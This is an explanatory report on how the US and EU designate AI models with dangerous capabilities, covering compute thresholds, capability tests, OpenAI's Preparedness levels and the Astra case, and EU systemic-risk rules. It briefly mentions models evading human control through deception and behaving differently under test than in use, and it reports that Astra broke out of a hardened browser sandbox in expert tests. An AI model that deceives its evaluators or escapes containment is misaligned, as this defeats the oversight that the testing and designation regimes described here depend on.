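# How governments identify AI models with dangerous capabilities, and what would open those decisions to scrutiny

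## What it means for a government to designate an AI model as dangerous

An AI model is a computer program that a developer trains by running a very large number of calculations over text, code and other data until it can produce useful material of the same kind. General-purpose models, such as those behind ChatGPT and Claude, can write software, explain chemistry and carry out long tasks with little supervision. Some can also find unknown flaws in other people's computer systems and write code to exploit them. Since 2023, governments have begun to single out particular models for special treatment. The United States started with a reporting rule based on computing power, the European Union has a legal category for models with systemic risk, and in June 2026 Executive Order 14409 created a classified US category for models with advanced hacking ability.

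Officials have to pick the dangerous models out of many, often before release, when few people outside the company have used them. The developer holds the training records, most of the test results and the model itself. *AI Model Registries* (McKernon, Glasser and colleagues, 2024) observed that governments must rely on whatever developers volunteer. They still do under the American scheme of 2026, whose arrangement for government access is voluntary, according to Defense One (2026). The developer does not know everything a model can do, either. *Frontier AI Regulation* (Anderljung, Barnhart and colleagues, 2023) pointed out that particular abilities can improve quite suddenly as models grow, nobody can test for every possible task, and users keep discovering new abilities after release.

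### Frontier models, dangerous capabilities and designations

A frontier model is a general-purpose AI model that matches or exceeds the capabilities of the most advanced models of its time. The definition is relative, so a model can drop out of the category without changing. *Frontier AI Safety and Governance 2026* (2026) therefore sets no fixed threshold for size or computing power.

A dangerous capability is an ability of a model that could contribute to severe harm, such as carrying out cyberattacks or helping to make biological weapons. A model can have one without being close to the frontier. Anderljung and colleagues cite a narrow drug-discovery system that produced over 40,000 candidates, including known chemical weapons, when researchers set it to look for toxic molecules. A frontier model, meanwhile, might excel at translation and tax law and pose no unusual danger. Anderljung and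 colleagues nonetheless defined frontier models as highly capable ones that could have sufficiently dangerous capabilities. They acknowledged that, under this definition, an official must form some view of the danger before knowing whether the rules apply. Some co-authors preferred to define the frontier by new and broad capability alone.

A designation is an official decision that places a named model in a category with consequences attached. It differs from testing, which produces a finding about what the model did, and from restriction, which limits what the developer may release, or to whom. A government can do any of the three without the others and can assign them to different bodies. In the United States, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI, renamed CAISSI in autumn 2026) tests frontier models, but the June order gave other agencies the task of setting the threshold for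 designation, as the Office of Senator Budd noted in its *CAISI Letter* (2026). The order's text, published in the Federal Register as *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026), also disclaims any mandatory licence for releasing models, so the American designation does not by itself restrict anything. Developers still cannot refuse it. Christopher Koopman, chief executive of the Abundance Institute, a US policy group, wrote in a post reported by Breaking Defense (2026), "You can decline the program. You can't decline the label." Customers, insurers and foreign governments may well react to a label even where it has little legal effect.

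### The seven parts of a designation mechanism

Every mechanism of this kind has to settle seven matters, whether or not anyone writes the answers down:

- purpose: the harm that the government wants to prevent;
- trigger: the fact that brings a model into the process, such as its training compute, a test score or a reported incident;
- evidence: the material that the decider may use, and who produces it;
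- threshold: the line between the models that qualify and the rest;
- decider: the person or body that makes the decision;
- consequence: what changes for the developer and for others afterwards;
- review or removal: the route by which someone can contest the designation or bring it to an end.

Critics of the American scheme have demanded several of these. Tech Policy Press' *Five Questions the US Government Should Answer* calls for an unclassified statement of the capability categories, the standard of evidence and the decision process.

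Suppose a company named Calder has trained a model, Marlin, and plans to release it in June. The legislature's purpose is to keep tools that can take over hospital and power-company networks away from attackers until the operators have repaired those networks. Marlin also writes persuasive propaganda, but the agency must ignore that because it falls outside the legislature's purpose.

The trigger is a training run above a set size. Calder's run exceeds that size, so Calder notifies the agency, which opens a file. At this point nobody has found Marlin dangerous. Some compute rules use a single number as both trigger and threshold, so the two are easy to confuse. For evidence, the agency's testers try Marlin on 40 simulated networks, and Calder hands over its own test logs. Marlin takes over 11 of the 40. Calder objects that the testers gave Marlin a scanning program that no customer would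 receive with it. Without the scanner, Marlin takes over 9.

The threshold is 10, so Marlin's designation now depends on which test results the rules count. If testers may use any tool that an ordinary attacker could obtain, the score that counts is 11, because the scanner is free to download. There is a good reason for such a rule. A model's abilities depend partly on its tools, as Anderljung and colleagues stress, so a test without them understates what real users will be able to do. Even so, a difference of two networks decides whether Marlin is designated. *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (2025) notes that most risks vary continuously, while thresholds divide them at a discrete point.

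The head of the national cyber agency reads the testers' findings and designates Marlin. Calder must then give hospitals and power companies 30 days' access before general release, so that they can look for weaknesses in their own networks, but the model is not banned. Calder then has 14 days to ask a separate panel for a new test, and the designation lapses after a year unless the agency renews it. Without the one-year limit, Marlin would stay designated long after the operators had repaired their networks, or after weaker and cheaper models could do the same.

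### False positives and false negatives

A false positive occurs when a government designates a model that does not pose the danger in question, and a false negative when it fails to designate one that does.

Marlin's test shows why a government cannot avoid both false positives and false negatives by moving the threshold. If the legislature wants to catch models that would take over at least a quarter of such networks over many trials, the threshold is 10 in 40. But scores on 40 networks vary by chance. If the results are independent, a model with a true success rate of 20 per cent will still reach 10 or more about 27 per cent of the time, which is a false positive. A model with a true rate of 30 per cent will fall short about 20 per cent of the time, which is a false negative. Raising the threshold to 13 cuts false positives for the weaker model to about 4 per cent, but the test then misses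 the stronger one about 58 per cent of the time. To reduce both errors at once, the agency needs more or better evidence.

False positives and false negatives harm different people. A false positive harms the developer through delay, legal work and lost sales, and it also harms customers who have to wait for a harmless product. Some of those customers may be defenders who wanted the model to repair their own systems. A false negative harms the victims of a later attack, who had no part in the decision. *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026), which discusses thresholds for auditing AI companies, says that tolerance for the two errors is likely to differ between groups. Governments probably hear more about false positives, because a company knows when it has been delayed, while nobody can yet name the people whom a missed model will harm.

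The errors also differ in how easily they can be undone. A review can end a mistaken designation, but no one can recall a model once its weights, the numbers that make up the trained program, are on the internet. In February 2023 Meta gave approved researchers access to the weights of its LLaMA model, and within a week, according to Anderljung and colleagues, users had posted them on several websites. This is a reason to lean towards false positives when the harm would be severe and the release irreversible, but a weak one when the developer keeps the model on its own servers and can withdraw it.

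### Compute, capability tests and orders aimed at one model

Training compute is the total number of arithmetic operations used to train a model, measured in floating-point operations (FLOP). *A Multi-Tiered AI Accessibility Model (MAIAM)* (2026) notes that regulators have used it as a proxy for capability. Its advantages are mostly practical. Anderljung and colleagues call a compute threshold simple and objective, and a developer can calculate the figure from its plans before training starts. Compute also tracks how much a developer can spend. Anderljung and colleagues estimate that the computing for a run of 10^26 FLOP would cost nearly $100 million or more at 2023 prices.

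Because a compute trigger measures the computation used to train a model rather than what the model can do, it captures large models that are harmless and misses small ones that are dangerous. The misses become more common over time as better algorithms produce more capable models from the same amount of computation. *Frontier AI Auditing* adds that developers now gain much of their improvement from later rounds of training by trial and reward, and from extra computation while the model is in use. *Beyond Training* (2026) finds that existing compute rules impose no duties based on computation during use, and concludes that the rules still work as a first screen but not as a complete regime. According to *The Closing Window* (2026), compute thresholds work only if advanced models need large clusters of machines that somebody monitors and models below the threshold remain harmless.

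Lowering the compute threshold does not work well. *Small models, big threats* (2026) compared the computing needs of several harmful campaigns with those of ordinary tasks such as spam detection, call transcription and protein-structure prediction, and found that limits low enough to stop the harmful uses would also have disrupted a great deal of legitimate business and academic work. The existing rules also rely on developers' own figures, with no independent technical means of checking them, according to *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026).

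A capability evaluation directly tests whether a model can do dangerous things, but it can only be run once the model exists. Its typical error is the false negative, because testers look for the abilities they have thought of, with limited tools and time. Failing to find an ability is therefore weak evidence that the model lacks it. Machine-learning models also sometimes behave differently under test than in use. *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* (2025) rejects evaluations as the main trigger for a pause in AI development because they miss unknown failure modes, but would use them to adjust the compute threshold over time. A similar approach seems sensible for designation, with a crude early measure to choose which models to examine and a test to decide which to designate.

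The remaining kind of trigger is the case-by-case order, in which officials act on a particular fact about one model. Harris and Cho describe a recent example in *US Federal Government And Anthropic*. On 12 June 2026 the US Commerce Department reportedly put export controls on two Anthropic models, Mythos 5 and Fable 5, and it lifted them on 30 June. Officials can issue an order quickly, and they can use it against an unforeseen danger. The characteristic error is inconsistency, because officials may treat two equally capable models differently. Without a general threshold, an outsider cannot tell which decision was the mistake. Orders are also the kind of trigger most open to use for narrow political interests, an abuse that Anderljung and colleagues feared.

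### Why developers' own danger levels do not settle the matter

The leading developers already grade their models for dangerous capabilities. OpenAI's internal policy, the Preparedness Framework, has two main levels, High and Critical. According to the definitions quoted in *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025), a High capability significantly increases existing routes to severe harm, and a Critical one presents a meaningful risk of a new route with no ready precedent. If these levels were reliable and comparable, a government could adopt them instead of grading models itself.

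OpenAI's handling of GPT-6 Astra in 2026 is the best test so far. On 7 August, in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026), OpenAI announced that it had concluded the night before that it could not rule out a Critical level of cyber capability, and that it was pausing internal work on Astra that did not meet stricter security controls. It confirmed the level on 1 September in *Path to Astra* (2026). A model is Critical in this field if it can find and exploit previously unknown flaws of every severity in many well-protected real-world systems without human help, or if it can devise and carry out new kinds of attack on such targets when given only a general goal. In expert-led tests, Astra had broken out of a hardened browser's protections to run commands on the host computer, and had gained full control of a hardened operating system from an ordinary user's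 account. OpenAI still released Astra on 3 September, with strengthened protections (*Safety overview*, 2026). The company's highest danger level therefore sets conditions on release rather than prohibiting it. Axios reported in *OpenAI to limit access to Astra's most powerful cyber tools* (2026) that OpenAI had warned the protections might block legitimate tasks, including some unrelated to cybersecurity.

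The process is weak because OpenAI largely controls all seven parts. It wrote the purpose and the threshold, produced most of the evidence, made the decision and chose the consequences. Review is also largely internal. *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026), by OpenAI, names the company's own Safety Advisory Group and a committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* scored the company at 25 per cent for outside validation of its risk models. OpenAI can also change the rules on its own. Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach*, reported on 18 August, between the first warning and the final classification, that the company was rewriting the framework. The rewrite may have made the rules stricter, but OpenAI could loosen them in the same way.

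Even an honestly assigned level would cover only one company's models. Anthropic and Google DeepMind have their own frameworks, and a rival's model with Astra's abilities might be given a different level or none. According to InfoCom's *Η OpenAI προτείνει όρια και δικλίδες ασφαλείας για την υπερνοημοσύνη* (2026), a Greek press report, OpenAI complained that it has to make safety choices without knowing whether other laboratories apply comparable standards. It proposed common limits based on a measure of how well a model predicts text. Outsiders cannot verify the values OpenAI published for this measure, because they come from its internal code.

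The developers' side of the argument still deserves weight. OpenAI went from a doubtful test result to a pause within days, while *The Many Open Questions* (Conner 2026) noted that the American government's framework was still unpublished on 13 October, more than four months after the order that called for it. Developers also understand their own evidence best. When Astra scored 100 per cent on ExploitBench, a public test of writing attacks for known flaws, OpenAI suspected contamination, the presence of test material in the training data, and built a new test from 20 more recent flaws. An outside tester who could not see the training data would have had much more trouble judging that risk. The levels have also constrained OpenAI, which delayed parts of Astra's development and later held back a successor, GPT-6.1 Astra, because it needed more time to meet its safety standards.

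These advantages are a reason to use the developer's knowledge, but someone else can still check it. Daily Sabah reported in *OpenAI, Anthropic models vulnerable to state-backed hackers* that Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, has called for independent evaluators to have access to developers' internal systems. Other dangerous fields already work this way. Under the US Federal Select Agent Program, which McKernon and colleagues describe, organisations that hold listed hazardous substances must disclose what they have, who has access to it and how they protect it, and government inspectors then verify the answers.

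## The first US reporting rule, based on training compute, 2023 to 2025

Executive Order 14110, which President Biden signed on 30 October 2023, was the first American attempt to require developers to report on powerful models rather than volunteer information. It described the models of concern by what they could do, but the duty to report depended on whether the computation used to train them passed a threshold. The Commerce Department then used the same threshold in a proposed reporting rule in September 2024 and an export control in January 2025. None of these measures was in force by late November 2026.

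### A definition by capability and a trigger by compute

The Executive Office of the President's *Executive Order on the Safe, Secure, and Trustworthy Development and Use* (2023) defined a "dual-use foundation model" as one trained on broad data, generally by self-supervision (predicting parts of the data from other parts, without human labels). The model must have at least tens of billions of parameters, the numbers that training adjusts, and work across a wide range of contexts. It must also perform well at tasks that pose a serious risk to security, the economy or public health, or be easy to modify so that it does. The order gave three examples: making it substantially easier for non-experts to obtain chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons; enabling powerful cyberattacks by finding and exploiting flaws automatically; and evading human control through deception.

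A model with the underlying ability met the definition even if its safeguards made it refuse every request for help with a weapon. This is sensible, since users often find ways around refusals, and anyone who steals the weights can train the refusals away. But the definition specified no test or score, so two careful officials could disagree about whether a model lowered a barrier "substantially", and a company could not work out in advance whether it was about to build such a model.

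The order left the Secretary of Commerce to set technical conditions for reporting and to update them regularly. Until then, Section 4.2 (Federal Register, 2023) applied the reporting duty to any model trained with more than 10^26 operations, or more than 10^23 if the training data were mainly biological sequences. The section gave no reasons for either figure, though the lower threshold for biology presumably reflected a fear that smaller, specialised models could be dangerous in that field.

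The interim trigger could miss models that met the definition. If a company had trained a 20-billion-parameter model with 10^24 operations and found that it was unusually good at breaking into computer systems, the company would not have had to report anything to the government.

Elsewhere the order treated compute as proof of capability. It directed Commerce to propose rules requiring American cloud providers to report foreign customers who trained large models with potential for malicious hacking. Until Commerce set its own conditions, a model counted as having that potential if training it took more than 10^26 operations and used a sufficiently large cluster of machines, whether or not anyone had examined what the model could do.

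### What companies had to report, and under what authority

Companies had to describe their current and planned training, state who owned and held the model's weights, and explain how they protected both the training and the weights. They also had to report the results of red-team tests, in which testers attack a model to find its flaws, and any measures they had taken to meet safety objectives. The National Institute of Standards and Technology was to write guidance for these tests. Before that guidance existed, companies had to report the results of any tests they had already run on biological weapons, software exploits, influence over real or virtual events, and self-replication, but the reporting section did not require them to run any tests.

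Owners of large computing clusters had to report each cluster's location and computing power. The interim threshold was a theoretical maximum of 10^20 operations per second. At that speed, a cluster would take about eleven and a half days to perform 10^26 operations, the threshold for reporting a model. Real clusters run well below their theoretical maximum, so a month is more realistic.

Companies sent the reports to the Commerce Department, which collected them under the Defense Production Act of 1950. The Act lets the President demand information from companies to study whether American industry can support the national defence. The reporting requirement did not make companies get a licence for a model, and it gave Commerce no power to stop a model's release.

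The choice of law also affected the rule's stated purpose. Commerce's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), which administers export controls, began its explanation of the proposed rule in the Federal Register (2024) with military suppliers. It said that makers of aircraft, tanks and missile launchers use AI, so the government needed to know how many companies were building advanced models, how reliable those models were, and whether it should stimulate more development. Its last reason was the danger that adversaries might use the models to develop weapons. Commerce justified a search for dangerous models largely as a survey of the defence industry, and an outsider would have struggled to tell which purpose would govern later decisions.

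### How to estimate training compute

The standard estimate for a language model is:

C ≈ 6 × N × D

Here C is the number of operations, N is the number of parameters and D is the number of tokens, the word fragments on which the developer trains the model. The 6 is the approximate number of operations per parameter for each token. The computer uses two to process the token, multiplying each parameter by a number and adding the result to a running total, and about four more to work out how to adjust the parameters. The formula leaves out some smaller calculations, but it is accurate enough to show whether most models are above or below a threshold.

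BIS specified in its 2024 proposal that a multiplication and its paired addition count as two operations. Without this rule, a company could have counted the pair as one and halved its total.

Meta's Llama 3.1 405B, released in July 2024, has 405 billion parameters, and Meta trained it on 15.6 trillion tokens. Its estimated training compute is therefore 6 × (4.05 × 10^11) × (1.56 × 10^13), or about 3.8 × 10^25 operations. This is well under half of the US threshold of 10^26 but nearly four times the 10^25 at which the European Union presumes systemic risk. Meta would have needed about 41 trillion tokens to reach the US threshold with a model of the same size.

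### The proposed reporting rule of September 2024

BIS first gathered the information through a mandatory survey, sent on 26 January 2024 to companies it had identified as building or planning such models. In September it proposed to make the reporting regular. Any American person or company that carried out a training run above 10^26 operations, or planned one within six months, would notify BIS by email each quarter. BIS would reply with questions, which the company would have 30 days to answer. A company with nothing further to report would have to confirm this for seven quarters in a row before it could stop notifying BIS. A notice due on 15 April would cover plans up to 15 October, so officials could have learned of a large run months before there was a model to test.

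The proposal dealt with one obvious weakness of compute rules by defining training to include fine-tuning, the later rounds that adapt a model after its main training. It gave reinforcement learning from human feedback as an example. But where the order had counted the computing power used to train a model, the proposal referred to a training run and didn't explain whether to add successive runs together. A company that trained one model in two stages of 6 × 10^25 operations each could have argued that neither was reportable. On a plain reading, the definition also left out the computation that one model uses to write training material for another.

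BIS estimated that between zero and 15 companies exceeded its thresholds for models and clusters, all of them well-resourced technology firms. It estimated that the paperwork would take 5,000 hours a year in total, or about 330 hours for each company if there were 15, so a false positive would have been a very small burden for these companies.

The public would also have learned little. The Defense Production Act forbids officials to publish such information unless the President determines that withholding it is contrary to the national defence, and BIS promised to keep every submission confidential. The threshold was public, but outsiders could not have found out which models companies had reported or whether a company had left one out.

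### The export control on model weights

In January 2025, in the last days of the Biden administration, BIS used the same threshold for export controls, which are much stricter than a reporting requirement. Its AI Diffusion Rule dealt mainly with exports of advanced chips, but it also created an export classification, ECCN 4E091, for model weights. The abstract in the Federal Register describes a control on "certain advanced closed-weight dual-use AI models", meaning models whose developers have not published the weights. The law firm Faegre Drinker (2025) puts the threshold at more than 10^26 operations.

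Jenner & Block's *What's Next for the AI Diffusion Rule* explains that the effect depended on the destination. Companies could not export the weights to arms-embargoed countries, including China and Russia. Elsewhere, only companies headquartered in the most trusted tier, which included 18 American allies, could store the weights, and their data centres had to meet strict standards for cybersecurity, physical security, staff and suppliers. BIS also warned American cloud providers to look for signs of diversion when they trained an advanced model for the US subsidiary of a foreign company and handed over the weights.

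Open-weight models were exempt. This was partly unavoidable, since a licence requirement cannot keep weights from China if anyone can download them. Still, the control would have treated two models with equal compute and abilities differently if only one developer had published its weights. It is better understood as a way to protect a valuable secret than as a judgement that a particular model was dangerous. It also applied only to weights, whereas the export-control order of June 2026 may have covered the models themselves, a step that Mayer Brown (2026) called novel.

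### How the three measures ended

President Trump revoked Executive Order 14110 on 20 January 2025, the day he took office. BIS had not finalised its reporting rule by then, and the rule lapsed without binding anyone. AGORA's *Establishment of Reporting Requirements for the Development of Advanced Artificial Intelligence Models* (2024), an entry in a database of AI laws, lists the rule only as a proposal.

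The control on weights formally lasted longer. On 13 May 2025, two days before companies had to start complying, Commerce announced that it would rescind the diffusion rule and would not enforce it in the meantime. BIS blamed the previous administration's "ill-conceived and counterproductive AI policies". But a year later, GAO, the audit office of Congress, concluded in its decision *U.S. Department of Commerce, Bureau of Industry and Security* (2026) that the rule was still legally in effect because Commerce had not taken the steps needed to remove it. GAO also concluded that the non-enforcement policy was itself a rule, which Commerce should have submitted to Congress.

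Commerce drafted a replacement but withdrew it in March 2026, according to CNA's *US Commerce Department withdraws planned rule on AI chip exports*. Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) records that a new interim rule removed ECCN 4E091 on 19 November 2026. Until then, the regulations had for eighteen months contained a licence requirement that officials had orders to ignore.

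### How well training compute identifies dangerous models

A developer can calculate its training compute in advance, so a compute trigger gives the government time to prepare its testers during training. It also limits favouritism. The 10^26 threshold was public and officials did not have to judge the model, so they had little room to favour one company over another with an equally large training run.

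A fixed compute threshold can quickly become outdated as algorithms improve. If the computation needed for a given ability halves every year, an ability that took 10^26 operations in October 2023 would take 2.5 × 10^25 by October 2025. The order provided for updates, but BIS wrote in 2024 that updating the conditions might limit the number of additional companies affected, which suggests that it expected to raise the threshold. A higher threshold would have reduced the paperwork but left increasingly capable models unreported.

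In 2025 the Chinese developer DeepSeek supplied some of the clearest public evidence that a model's capabilities can rise sharply with little extra training compute. Its V3 model has 671 billion parameters but uses only 37 billion for any one token, and only those count in the formula for training compute. With 14.8 trillion training tokens, the total is about 3.3 × 10^24 operations, a thirtieth of the American reporting threshold. DeepSeek then trained the same base model further in reasoning and released it as R1 in January 2025. By the company's own figures, R1 solved 79.8 per cent of the problems from a 2024 American mathematics competition, against 39.2 per cent for V3 and 79.2 per cent for OpenAI's o1. The extra training took about 5 per cent as much chip time as V3 had. The proposed American rule would have counted that training, but a 5 per cent increase in the total would have given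 an official almost no indication that the score had doubled.

DeepSeek also used distillation, in which a developer trains a smaller model on a larger one's answers. It trained a 32-billion-parameter model from Alibaba's Qwen series on about 800,000 examples produced largely with R1, and reported that the model scored 72.6 per cent in competition mathematics. These results show that models of similar ability can use very different amounts of training compute, though competition mathematics is not hacking and the results do not show that R1 was dangerous. A stronger model can even use less compute than a weaker one from the same company. The research group Epoch AI estimated in 2025 that OpenAI had used less training compute for GPT-5 than for its weaker predecessor, GPT-4.5.

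For 2026 the gap is harder to measure, because the leading American companies mostly keep their training compute secret. The abandoned reporting rule would have given the government those figures, but not the amount of computation that models perform while in use. The published criteria by which OpenAI placed Astra at its Critical level also did not include the size of the training run.

Defenders of compute thresholds reply that compute is only a first filter, and *Beyond Training* reached the same conclusion. The 2023 order fits that description fairly well. Its thresholds were provisional, and crossing them meant filing a report, with test results that officials could follow up. A first filter can catch harmless models, which the next stage will clear, but it must not miss many dangerous ones, because they never reach that stage. By BIS's own account, all or virtually all models in use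 in 2024 fell below the 10^26 threshold.

The value of a compute threshold therefore depends largely on whether new dangers appear first in the largest models. If they do, a threshold near the frontier gives early warning, and officials know what to test for by the time smaller models can do the same things. This is plausible for general skills such as hacking, but less so for biology, where the order set a threshold a thousand times lower. Even if dangers do appear first in the largest models, 10^26 operations was a reasonable basis for asking a few rich companies for information but a poor one for requiring an export licence, because the restriction would have applied before anyone in government had looked at what the model could do.

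## The European Union's list of models with systemic risk

The European Union's AI Act, in force since August 2024, has a category for general-purpose AI models with systemic risk. Like the American order of 2023, the Act relies first on training compute, but its threshold is ten times lower. Developers can argue that their models do not belong in the category, and the European Commission, the EU's executive, can add models below the threshold. Developers' duties for models in the category began on 2 August 2025. A year later the Commission gained the power to enforce them through its AI Office.

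### The presumption at 10^25 operations

Article 51 of the Act, in the European Commission's online text, classifies a general-purpose model as having systemic risk if it has "high impact capabilities", or if the Commission decides that it has equivalent capabilities or impact. Recital 111, an explanatory passage reproduced on the law firm Mishcon de Reya's reference page *Annex 13 Criteria for the Designation of General-Purpose AI models*, defines high-impact capabilities as those that match or exceed those of the most advanced models. This is almost the definition of a frontier model. It does not mention danger, because the legislators assumed that systemic risks result from particularly high capabilities.

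Comparing every new model with the most advanced ones would be slow, so the Act presumes that a model has high-impact capabilities if its developer used more than 10^25 operations to train it. Such a model enters the systemic-risk category automatically, without the Commission designating it, so there is no official decision for anyone to examine.

The 10^25 figure is cumulative. It includes the computation used for pre-training, fine-tuning and generating synthetic training data. Suppose a developer uses 8 × 10^24 operations for pre-training, 1.5 × 10^24 to generate synthetic data with another model, and 10^24 for fine-tuning. The total is 1.05 × 10^25, so the model is in the category even though no single stage reached 10^25.

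The threshold is also low by current standards. A cluster just large enough to be reportable under the American order would perform 10^25 operations in under two and a half days at half its theoretical maximum speed.

### Notification and the right to object

In the European Commission's text, Article 52 gives a developer two weeks to notify the Commission after the model meets the condition, or after "it becomes known that it will be met". Developers have to reserve computing time for a large run in advance, so they often have to notify the Commission before the model exists. In *The Commissions’ enforcement powers related to AI Act obligations*, the Commission likewise tells developers to notify it when they know they are developing one of the most advanced models.

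The duty to notify covers any model with high-impact capabilities, even one trained with less than 10^25 operations. Below that threshold, the developer must judge for itself whether its model matches the best available, because Article 51 mentions benchmarks but doesn't set any. A company that doesn't want to notify could probably find a benchmark on which its model scores below the best.

When a developer notifies the Commission of a model, it can argue that the model, "exceptionally" and because of its specific characteristics, does not present systemic risks. Under the Commission's guidelines of July 2025, these arguments must rest on the model's capabilities, according to Technology's Legal Edge's *European Commission publishes guidelines on obligations for general purpose AI models* (2025). The Commission must reject arguments it finds insufficiently substantiated, and the model then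 remains classified as having systemic risk.

This is difficult because the developer has to show that a danger is absent, which tests can rarely establish. A developer that notifies before training has no model to test and must argue from its plans or from smaller models. A company that used 2 × 10^25 operations to train a model for translating speech and describing video, with little training on code or science, might still have a plausible case. The case would presumably be much weaker for a general assistant that has only learned to refuse dangerous requests, because it still has the underlying ability.

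Article 52 sets no deadline for the Commission's reply. Nor does it suspend the developer's duties while the Commission considers the arguments.

### How the Commission can add a model

The Commission can designate a model on its own initiative, including one whose developer failed to notify it. To judge whether the model's capabilities or impact are equivalent to high-impact capabilities, it must consider the seven criteria in Annex XIII. Four concern the model's number of parameters, training data, training compute, and types of input and output. If the training compute is unknown, for example because the company keeps it secret, the Commission can use estimates of cost, training time or energy consumption. A fifth criterion covers the model's capabilities, including its benchmark results, its autonomy, its ability to learn new tasks and the tools it can use. The last two concern its business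 users and end users.

The annex sets no weights for its criteria and no pass mark, so a developer cannot calculate whether its model qualifies. According to a European Commission FAQ, autonomy or tool use can be decisive. This makes sense for hacking, because a model that can run programs and act on the results is much more useful to an attacker than one that only gives advice.

Only the criterion for business users includes a number. If at least 10,000 registered business users established in the EU have access to a model, the law presumes that it has a high impact on the internal market. The presumption settles only that criterion, and the Commission still has to make an overall assessment. A reasonable argument for counting users is that a fault in a model on which thousands of companies depend could harm all of them at once. But a dangerous hacking model might have only 50 users, far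 fewer than a popular model for drafting invoices, which could easily pass 10,000. Users can also be counted only after release, which is too late to prepare for the danger, and the count works badly for open-weight models because companies can download the weights without registering with the developer. Röttger, Hovy and colleagues (2025) examined the criterion in *General-Purpose AI Model Reach as a Criterion for Systemic Risk*, an external study for the Commission's Joint Research Centre.

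The power to designate lets the Commission cover models such as DeepSeek's R1, which scored highly in competition mathematics but was trained with only about a third of the computation at which the presumption applies. The Commission could cite those scores, the model's size and its training data, but might still decide that mathematical ability was not enough. Even if it designated R1, the duties would not apply until 2 August 2027, because the model was on the market before 2 August 2025.

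### Alerts from the scientific panel

Sixty independent experts sit on the scientific panel that advises the AI Office. The European Commission's text of Article 90 allows the panel to send a "qualified alert" if it has reason to suspect that a model poses a concrete, identifiable risk at EU level or meets the conditions of Article 51. The alert must include the relevant facts and the panel's reasons. Issuing one requires a simple majority of the members, or 31 votes if all 60 seats are filled, according to Springlex's *Article 18 Procedure to issue qualified alerts* (2025), which reproduces the implementing rules.

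The panel cannot designate a model itself, but its alerts may still matter because they could widen the Commission's power to test models. Article 92, in the European Commission's text, lets the AI Office demand access to a model, including its source code, and appoint independent experts to evaluate it. The office can do so to check a developer's compliance when written information is insufficient, or to investigate the risks of models already in the systemic-risk category. Neither purpose quite covers testing a smaller model to find out whether it belongs in that category. But after an alert, Article 90 lets the Commission use its investigative powers "for the purpose of assessing the matter", which presumably includes such a test.

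The Brussels Times reported in *EU's landmark AI Act imposes sweeping controls on tech giants* that the panel had held its first meeting by the time enforcement began. No alert is publicly known so far, though Article 90 does not require the panel or the Commission to publish alerts. The Commission has also opened a whistleblower tool and a channel for companies that build products on other developers' models, and it could learn of an unreported model through either one.

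### Reassessment

A developer whose model the Commission has designated can ask for a reassessment after six months. The request must give objective, detailed and new reasons that have arisen since the decision. If the Commission keeps the designation, the developer must wait another six months before asking again.

Because the reasons for reassessment must be new, it is a way to end an outdated designation rather than to correct one that was wrong from the start. If the Commission designated a model because it misread a test report, the report wouldn't count as new. The developer would have to persuade officials to correct the mistake voluntarily or challenge the decision in the EU courts.

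Article 52 provides for reassessment only of models that the Commission has designated. It does not mention models that joined the list automatically because of their training compute, whose developers could object at notification. High-impact capability is relative to the best models of the day, so a model can lose it even though its training compute never falls. Llama 3.1 405B, which is well above the compute threshold, was close to the frontier in 2024 and is far from it now. It would be odd to keep treating it as one of the most advanced models, but the Act sets no date on which its classification expires.

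### What the category requires, and the penalties

The developer of a model with systemic risk must evaluate it and test it adversarially, assess and mitigate its risks, report serious incidents to the Commission, and protect the model against theft and misuse (The Star, *AI models with systemic risks given pointers on how to comply*, 2025). The security duty extends to the physical infrastructure (Arab48, *قانون الذكاء الاصطناعي الأوروبي يدخل اختبار الإنفاذ العملي*, 2026). The developer must also meet the duties that apply to every general-purpose model, such as keeping technical documentation and publishing a summary of the training data. Some open-source models are exempt from parts of the documentation duty, but not those with systemic risk. The American control on weights, by contrast, exempted every open-weight model.

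Developers can show that they comply by following a voluntary code of practice, published in July 2025. One of its three chapters, on safety and security, applies only to models with systemic risk. The signatories include OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and Mistral.

The maximum fine under Article 101 is €15 million or 3 per cent of worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher, according to cash.ch's *Brüssel fordert Infos von OpenAI und Anthropic wegen KI-Angriffen*. The percentage sets the maximum for companies with a turnover above €500 million. A company with €20 billion in turnover could face a fine of up to €600 million, while a start-up with €50 million could face up to €15 million, which is 30 per cent of its turnover and might well force it to close.

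The Commission can also require a developer to reduce a risk, restrict a model's availability, withdraw it or recall it. A recall would achieve little for a model whose weights are already public.

### The list that nobody outside can find

Article 52 requires the Commission to publish a list of models with systemic risk and keep it up to date, while protecting trade secrets and confidential business information. By late 2026, there was no publicly known official list, designation of a model below 10^25 operations, or case in which a developer had successfully rebutted the presumption. Such designations or rebuttals may still have occurred, because the Act does not require the Commission to publish developers' arguments or its replies to them.

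The Commission evidently has some idea of whose models belong on the list, since it says on its enforcement powers page that "most of the relevant providers" have signed the code of practice. The public list of signatories is the nearest available substitute, but it names companies rather than models, and only some of a company's models may fall in the category. It also leaves out any developer that refused to sign.

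Outsiders can check compliance with a related duty, which requires every developer of a general-purpose model to publish a summary of its training data. Within a week of the start of enforcement, AIAL's *Enforcement day is here! 39 public summaries assessed, 20 still missing* (2026) reported that the group had found 39 summaries and believed 20 more were missing. Nobody outside the Commission can check notifications of systemic risk in the same way, because neither the notifications nor the resulting list is public.

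### Enforcement since August 2026

For the first year the AI Office relied on "technical compliance dialogues", informal discussions with developers, and it still describes these as its first choice. In March 2026 an official said that larger developers had been hesitant to share information, although some smaller ones had been forthcoming (Bertuzzi, 2026, *EU AI Office would like companies to be more active on compliance*).

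The AI Office first used its formal powers on 29 August 2026, when it sent legally binding requests for information. Mondaq's *The European Commission’s First Use Of EU AI Act Investigatory Powers* distinguishes two sets of requests. One asked about safety, security, independent external evaluations and monitoring of models after release. The other went to more than 30 companies that had not published detailed summaries of their training data or taken part in the informal dialogues. Some press reports merged the two, which makes the safety inquiry look larger than it may have been. Arab48, for example, described more than 30 companies, some Chinese, answering questions about safety.

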